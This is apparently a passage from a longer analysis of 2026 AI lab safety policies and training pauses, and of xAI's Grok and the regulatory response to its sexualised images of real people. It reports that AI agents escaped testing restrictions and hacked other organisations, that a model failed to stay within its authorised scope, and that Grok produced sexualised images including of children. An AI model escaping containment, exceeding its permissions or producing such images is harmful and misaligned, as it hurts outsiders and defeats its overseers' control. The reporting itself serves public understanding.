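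OpenAI keeps its requirements until something happens to justify an adjustment, whereas Anthropic's strictest requirements have, since February 2026, been recommendations that bind the company only under favourable conditions. In a race with a careless rival, both policies let the lab carry on with less protection than it thinks the industry needs.

### Revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a statement, added in April, that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the commitments don't cover. This makes clear that Anthropic may still pause, but outsiders could never show that it had failed to consider it.

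Another change, in late April, lets the trust that can elect most of Anthropic's board ask for outside review of the risk reports. The trust must now also approve the reviewers. This strengthens the policy, at least if the trust uses its new power.

The July revision narrowed the definition of a highly capable model, and therefore the conditions for a delay. The threshold now requires either that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI helps to double the pace of progress. If other sources of progress fell to half the old pace and AI tools made up the difference, the overall pace would stay the same and the threshold would not be met, even though AI was responsible for half the progress. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady pace is not. In August it judged that its models had not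 reached the threshold, but said it was less confident than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Zvi Mowshowitz expects labs to take such thresholds seriously but not literally. He expects them to move a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on a plainly dangerous model even if it crosses none. The second prediction fits what happened in the following weeks.

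### The pauses of 2026

Both companies held back work that their written promises did not clearly require them to stop. They did so after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their restrictions during testing or training and, in some cases, broke into other organisations' computers.

| Restraint | Duration | What softened the loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training aimed at preparing models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
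| OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The run then started |
| OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cyberattack abilities to a small group of testers | From 1 September | Most customers have no use for them |
| OpenAI stopped other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | From late September | GPT-6 Astra had come out three weeks earlier |
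| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | Reported on 28 September, with no new date | GPT-6.1 Sol, from the same generation, came out within days |
| Anthropic stopped outside cyberattack tests and paused its riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Claude Fable 5.1 came out the next day |
| Anthropic kept its most capable model, Model 2, for its own staff | Disclosed on 14 August | Staff use it to build later models |

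In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, often with access to software tools, and is rewarded for doing them well. Several of the pauses covered this stage because an agent that can run code or use the internet may do damage before anyone sells it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI kept Astra work stopped until teams had moved it to more secure systems. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that however long it took to bring training runs up to the requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". Anthropic had promised much the same in 2023, but withdrew the promise six months before OpenAI applied the rule to its own staff.

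OpenAI lost research time to the delays. At the growth rate used above, a complete two-week stop would leave a company about 5 percent smaller than otherwise, but the real loss was probably smaller because OpenAI kept selling its models. OpenAI's new monitoring is also a lasting expense, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put at about 20 percent of computing power. That is close to the 23.7 percent that Anthropic's first weapons classifiers added to the cost of each answer. If monitoring follows the same path as those classifiers, better engineering may soon remove most of the expense.

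OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By shelving it, OpenAI lost whatever customers would have paid for it above the price of other models. That amount is hard to estimate because many customers could buy GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol instead.

By keeping Model 2 private, Anthropic gives up sales of the model but still gets most of its research value. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. But on a general index of ability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or roughly a month of ordinary progress. Anthropic may have specialised it for internal work, or may have thought it too dangerous to sell or too useful to rivals. Mowshowitz adds that the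 low use of Fable 5 is another reason to hold back a stronger model. If few people would have bought Model 2, Anthropic lost little revenue by withholding it.

A model's release date is also a poor guide to its risk. Keeping Model 2 private protects outsiders from customers who would misuse it, but not from mistakes the model makes inside Anthropic, where staff use it heavily. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a model would tamper with the systems around it from "very low" to "low", a change SiliconANGLE attributes to the summer's incidents.

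### Why they held back

Security is the simplest explanation for the pauses. OpenAI stopped work involving agents with access to code, tools or the internet, and made better isolation and monitoring the condition for restarting it. An agent that can escape a test can also damage its developer's own systems, so the company had a selfish reason to stop, and outsiders benefited too. The pauses don't look like a response to customers, since OpenAI could have kept selling its existing models without pausing.

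Fear of liability probably helped. When one company's agent breaks into another company's computers, the victim knows who did it and can sue, unlike most victims of the diffuse or hard-to-trace harms discussed earlier. These break-ins are therefore better evidence of how labs treat harms their own agents cause than of how they would treat a customer's secret weapons project.

Investigations added pressure but can't explain the earliest steps, since OpenAI paused Astra work on 7 August and members of Congress did not write to Anthropic until 10 August. Greg Casar (2026), who organized that letter, complained in a second one on 2 September that Anthropic had not answered most of the questions. He noted that the company began reviewing its own test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that its earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic's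 pause followed both a rival's accident and an official inquiry. At the end of September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating the large labs.

Whether OpenAI acted from conscience is harder to test. Jakob Pachocki, its chief scientist, spoke of great urgency, and the company said its changes were not solely a response to one breach, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But OpenAI was rewriting its framework just as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, when keeping its promises was most inconvenient. It said the new rules would be tougher. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July. OpenAI disputes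 this and says the team still exists.

The two most visible sacrifices protected different people. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra partly protected customers, since a model that exceeds its permissions might delete their files or contact people without approval. The market would probably have punished its release. The limit on GPT-6 Astra's cyberattack abilities mostly protects outsiders, so it is a better test of whether protecting them costs little. Security teams outside the small group of testers get a less useful model, and some may look for another supplier.

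### OpenAI's position since October

OpenAI's annualised sales kept growing through the pauses, from $40 billion or slightly more in mid-August to a reported $50 billion in October. The company expects to grow another 40 percent by the end of the year, so pausing has not hurt it badly. These figures come from unnamed sources, and a pause in training would mostly affect sales of later models.

Competitors didn't gain an obvious advantage at first either, since Anthropic also had a weak third quarter. But when Mowshowitz reviewed the company's prospectus in thezvi, he thought Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have been a strong rival to Opus 5.5, shelving it gave Anthropic an opening. Mowshowitz still expected GPT-6.2, which suggests that OpenAI's development had slowed rather than stopped.

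OpenAI said in a post of 1 December that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. The company had an interest in saying so, because it was arguing in the same post for rules that would also bind its rivals.

OpenAI's conduct counts somewhat against the fair-weather reading, because it knew by September what a pause involved and began a broader one anyway. But the known pauses were short, and OpenAI had just released a successful model. Neither company has shown that it would hold back for six months while a rival took its customers.

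### Who would slow down first

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the speed of its progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to letting in the evaluators.

Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

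Anthropic's prospectus is consistent with Amodei's essay. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company won't slow down alone, and its central business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic also tells investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. The Responsible Scaling Policy's commitments to delay begin at about the same stage, when models can replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up progress. Anthropic would therefore have to consider stopping just as its main business plan began to succeed. Casar complained that Anthropic didn't answer when he asked whether it would pursue self-improving AI before adequate guardrails existed.

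OpenAI's December post made a similar argument. It proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and developers would have to show at each limit that their safeguards are adequate before going on. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. To help locate the limits, OpenAI decided to publish how its models' perplexity had changed over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a score of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations. OpenAI did not specify the threshold or explain how a lab would pass the check.

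Common rules would deal with the main objection to pausing alone, because a lab that stops when its rivals do loses few customers to them. But a lab can support such rules for years without giving anything up while it waits for the others to agree, and until they do, sincere and insincere supporters would behave the same way. The evaluators could reveal some of the difference, since they would see how a lab treats a dangerous result before its rivals or the public hear of it.

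## Grok, a chatbot marketed as having fewer restrictions

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that a lab that holds back alone falls behind its rivals. If limits that protect outsiders put a lab at such a disadvantage, a developer that advertises fewer limits should gain customers from more cautious ones. Elon Musk's company xAI has tried something close to this with its chatbot, Grok.

### What xAI promised

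xAI announced Grok on 4 November 2023. According to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Launches X’s AI Tool Grok, a ‘Rebellious’ Rival to ChatGPT*, the company promised that it would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Fortune (2023) reported another part of the pitch, which advised people who hate humour not to use it. xAI was selling Grok partly on other companies' refusals.

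Although xAI marketed Grok as having fewer restrictions, CryptoSlate noted that the company also promised to work on safeguards against catastrophic misuse. Grok's looser rules mainly concerned its tone and, later, sexual content, so the case is weak evidence about demand for a model that helps with weapons.

Two later features had the same appeal. Grok's image generator had a "Spicy" mode that produced sexual images and videos, and an "Unhinged" voice mode made the chatbot combative. Having few safeguards also saves money. Vergnolle, who studied how Musk's social network X complied with European law, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025 (Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

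### Images of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress the person or show them in a sexualised position. Grok often complied, and some of the people in the photographs were children. The people pictured were outsiders, and some may never have used Grok or X. Refusing would have protected them but brought the user no benefit.

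AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53 percent of the images, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had made three million sexualised images of women and children within days (LexisNexis, 2026). Vergnolle puts the number showing child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more.

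X first blamed its users, warning in an early January statement that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Musk answered some of the criticism with laughing emojis, according to UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images*.

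Governments moved faster than they usually do with AI companies:

| Date | Who acted | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | European Commission | Its spokesman called the images illegal |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the British media regulator | Demanded an explanation from X by 9 January |
| Early January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its internal Grok documents until the end of 2026 |
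| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation into X |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act |
| 14 October | Ofcom | Narrowed its case to illegal content, with no finding yet |
| Early December | European Union | Its ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect |

French ministers also complained to prosecutors, and India demanded explanations. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports the British deadline and the order to keep documents. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announces an investigation into whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok to its network.

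By 15 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but continued its investigation. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) described gaps in the change, which relied partly on blocking by country and reportedly covered Grok's public replies but not the Grok assistant inside X. That morning, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear. Reuters also found that Grok produced sexualised images after users said the subjects did not consent, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

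### Users and subscribers

Most of the public figures on Grok's use come from SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which acquired xAI and filed a prospectus in spring 2026. Grok's AI features had 117 million monthly users in March, out of about 550 million people using X or Grok, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). Vergnolle cites an outside estimate of 83.5 million for the last quarter of 2025. Based on these two figures, use appears to have grown 40 percent through the scandal, but SpaceX and the outside firm may have counted different things. SpaceX's total also includes people who used Grok only because it was built into X.

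Subscriptions are better evidence, since people had to pay. Revenue from X and Grok subscriptions rose by $365 million in 2025 and by $177 million in the first three months of 2026, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. The increase in the quarter of the scandal was almost half that of the whole previous year, so paying users evidently didn't leave in large numbers. It is harder to tell whether the looser rules attracted new ones, because SpaceX reports the two products' subscription revenue together and many of the subscribers may have joined before the scandal.

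Of the 6.3 million subscribers, 4.4 million paid for X and 1.9 million for Grok alone, according to Social Media Today. Those 1.9 million are 1.6 percent of Grok's monthly users. At the lowest American price of $10 a month, they would bring in

1.9 million × $10 × 12 = $228 million a year

and three times as much if they paid $30 on average. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was running at about $19 billion a year. Among consumers, ChatGPT is the better comparison, and AgentUpdate, in an unverified summary, gives it more than 900 million users a week.

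Advertisers also pay X, and they may have reacted to the images differently from subscribers. X's advertising sales fell by $100 million in the first quarter. SpaceX attributed the drop to an overhaul of its tools for advertisers and called it temporary. That may be the whole explanation, but it is also the one a company would prefer to give investors. If at least half the drop was due to the scandal, the lost sales offset more than a quarter of the rise in subscription revenue.

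Vergnolle cites a report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value.

### Business customers

SpaceX says in its prospectus (*S-1/A*) that it has "a limited number of customers for our AI products" compared with some competitors. Its AI segment, which includes X, had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about 2 percent more than its quarterly average in 2025. Anthropic's first-quarter revenue was about four times its 2025 quarterly average. SpaceX's AI segment also lost $2.47 billion from operations that quarter, roughly $3 for every dollar of revenue.

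Much of that revenue comes from advertising on a mature social network, so Grok alone may have grown much faster than the total. But a large business selling AI to companies would have been visible in the total.

The segment's largest known AI customer is Anthropic, which has agreed to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year to use its data centres. That is nearly five times what the whole segment earned in 2025. SpaceX stands to make far more from renting computers to a safety-branded lab than it has made from its own less restricted chatbot.

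Faster growth at the developer with fewer safeguards for third parties would have counted against the view that protecting outsiders costs little. xAI instead grew more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic, although the companies weren't well matched. xAI started later and had fewer established business customers. But Grok was cheap and had a ready audience on X, and SpaceX says Grok matched the best models on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning. Businesses mostly buy AI for other work, such as programming, so the score doesn't show that Grok was as useful to them.

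A deeper flaw in the comparison is that Grok's looser rules removed protections for buyers as well as outsiders. The shop that didn't want its chatbot explaining explosives wouldn't want it insulting visitors either. Gizmodo's *'MechaHitler' Is SpaceX's Problem Now* reports that SpaceX listed the Spicy and Unhinged modes among the risks to its reputation. Many businesses may have avoided Grok for that reason, without thinking about the people in the photographs. Their reluctance would then reflect the ordinary demand for reliable products that buyers describe in surveys.

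A clearer test would be a model that treats its customer well and helps that customer do anything to anyone else. The nearest case so far is the Pentagon, which wanted dependable suppliers without Anthropic's two limits and signed agreements with xAI, among others. So looser rules can help win a business buyer when the buyer wants the missing limit gone. But few companies have a use for the extra things that Grok allows.

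### Open models with their refusals removed

Some people want an unrestricted model enough to build one. Anybody can download and run an open model, and a skilled user can retrain or edit it until it stops refusing requests, then share the result. Download counts are a poor measure of demand for these versions, because one automated system can download the same file thousands of times, while a person can use a single copy every day for a year.

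Pasch's data from Chatbot Arena give a rough idea of how much demand mainstream models leave unmet. Of the 2.7 percent of answers that were ethical refusals, 30 percent were replies to requests that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. That gives

2.7% × 0.30 ≈ 0.8%

as the share of answers that refused a request the tool considered harmful. Mainstream developers can win back the users behind the other 1.9 percent by refusing less often, which leaves models without refusals with a small market of their own. The true figure could be higher, since people with the worst requests have good reason not to type them into a public website.

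This market seems to exist. Kireyev and Vitorino found that weaker open models compete for risky requests, and many OpenRouter customers use models for role-play, where refusals probably often annoy them. But someone who downloads a model and runs it at home pays its developer nothing, and someone who turns to it for a few refused requests may keep a subscription to Claude or ChatGPT for everything else. Losing such requests therefore costs the large labs little. But because users can take these requests elsewhere, the labs' refusals protect outsiders less than refusal rates suggest, wherever a weaker model is good enough to do the harm.

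Making a fake nude image of a neighbour is that kind of task.

### The penalty from law

xAI's customers didn't punish it much for the images, and some may have liked the feature. Governments have imposed costs, though slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) sets out the possible penalties: a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases a court order blocking the site in Britain.

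The size of the largest possible fine depends on which companies' revenue Ofcom counts. Ten percent of the AI segment's 2025 revenue would be about $320 million. Adding SpaceX's satellite internet business would raise it to about $1.46 billion. A fine deters a company only if

chance of the fine × its size > what the looser rule earns

If a tenth of the $177 million rise in subscription revenue came from looser rules and that gain recurred every quarter, it would be worth about $71 million a year. The expected cost of a $320 million fine would exceed one year of that gain if the chance of being fined were above 22 percent, and three years of it if the chance were above about 66 percent.

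SpaceX is taking the legal risk seriously. It warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of the investigations, Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters in April. Particle News, which summarises other outlets' reporting, says the company has set aside about $530 million for probable losses in lawsuits, including some over Grok's images. If that is right, the reserve, which also covers other disputes, is larger than the increase in subscription revenue in 2025.

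Regulators have also obtained changes without a ruling. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that British law did not let it investigate images made in the standalone Grok app. After discussions with the regulator, xAI, now called SpaceXAI, nevertheless blocked users of that app from generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothing. According to Ofcom, the company later stopped people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images there, and stopped companion characters such as "Ani" from having sexually explicit conversations with British users.

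These later restrictions apply only in Britain. In January the defence of Grok was that it obeys the laws of each country or state, so the strictness of its safeguards depends on where the user is. That works reasonably well for keeping children in Britain away from pornography, but badly for protecting a British woman from a user in a country with weaker laws, because an image made there can still reach her colleagues.

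The European ban applies to every supplier, so a company that blocks such images no longer risks losing users in Europe to a competitor that can legally allow them. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the new rule and would rather see the Commission enforce the old ones. X had published three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act. None assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". As of 3 December, more than ten months after opening its investigation, the Commission had not reached a decision.

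The harm from Grok's images was easier to prove than most harms from AI. Victims could see the images, the images could be traced to Grok, and nobody seriously argued that the worst were legal. Victims of a cyberattack planned with a model's help would rarely have such evidence.
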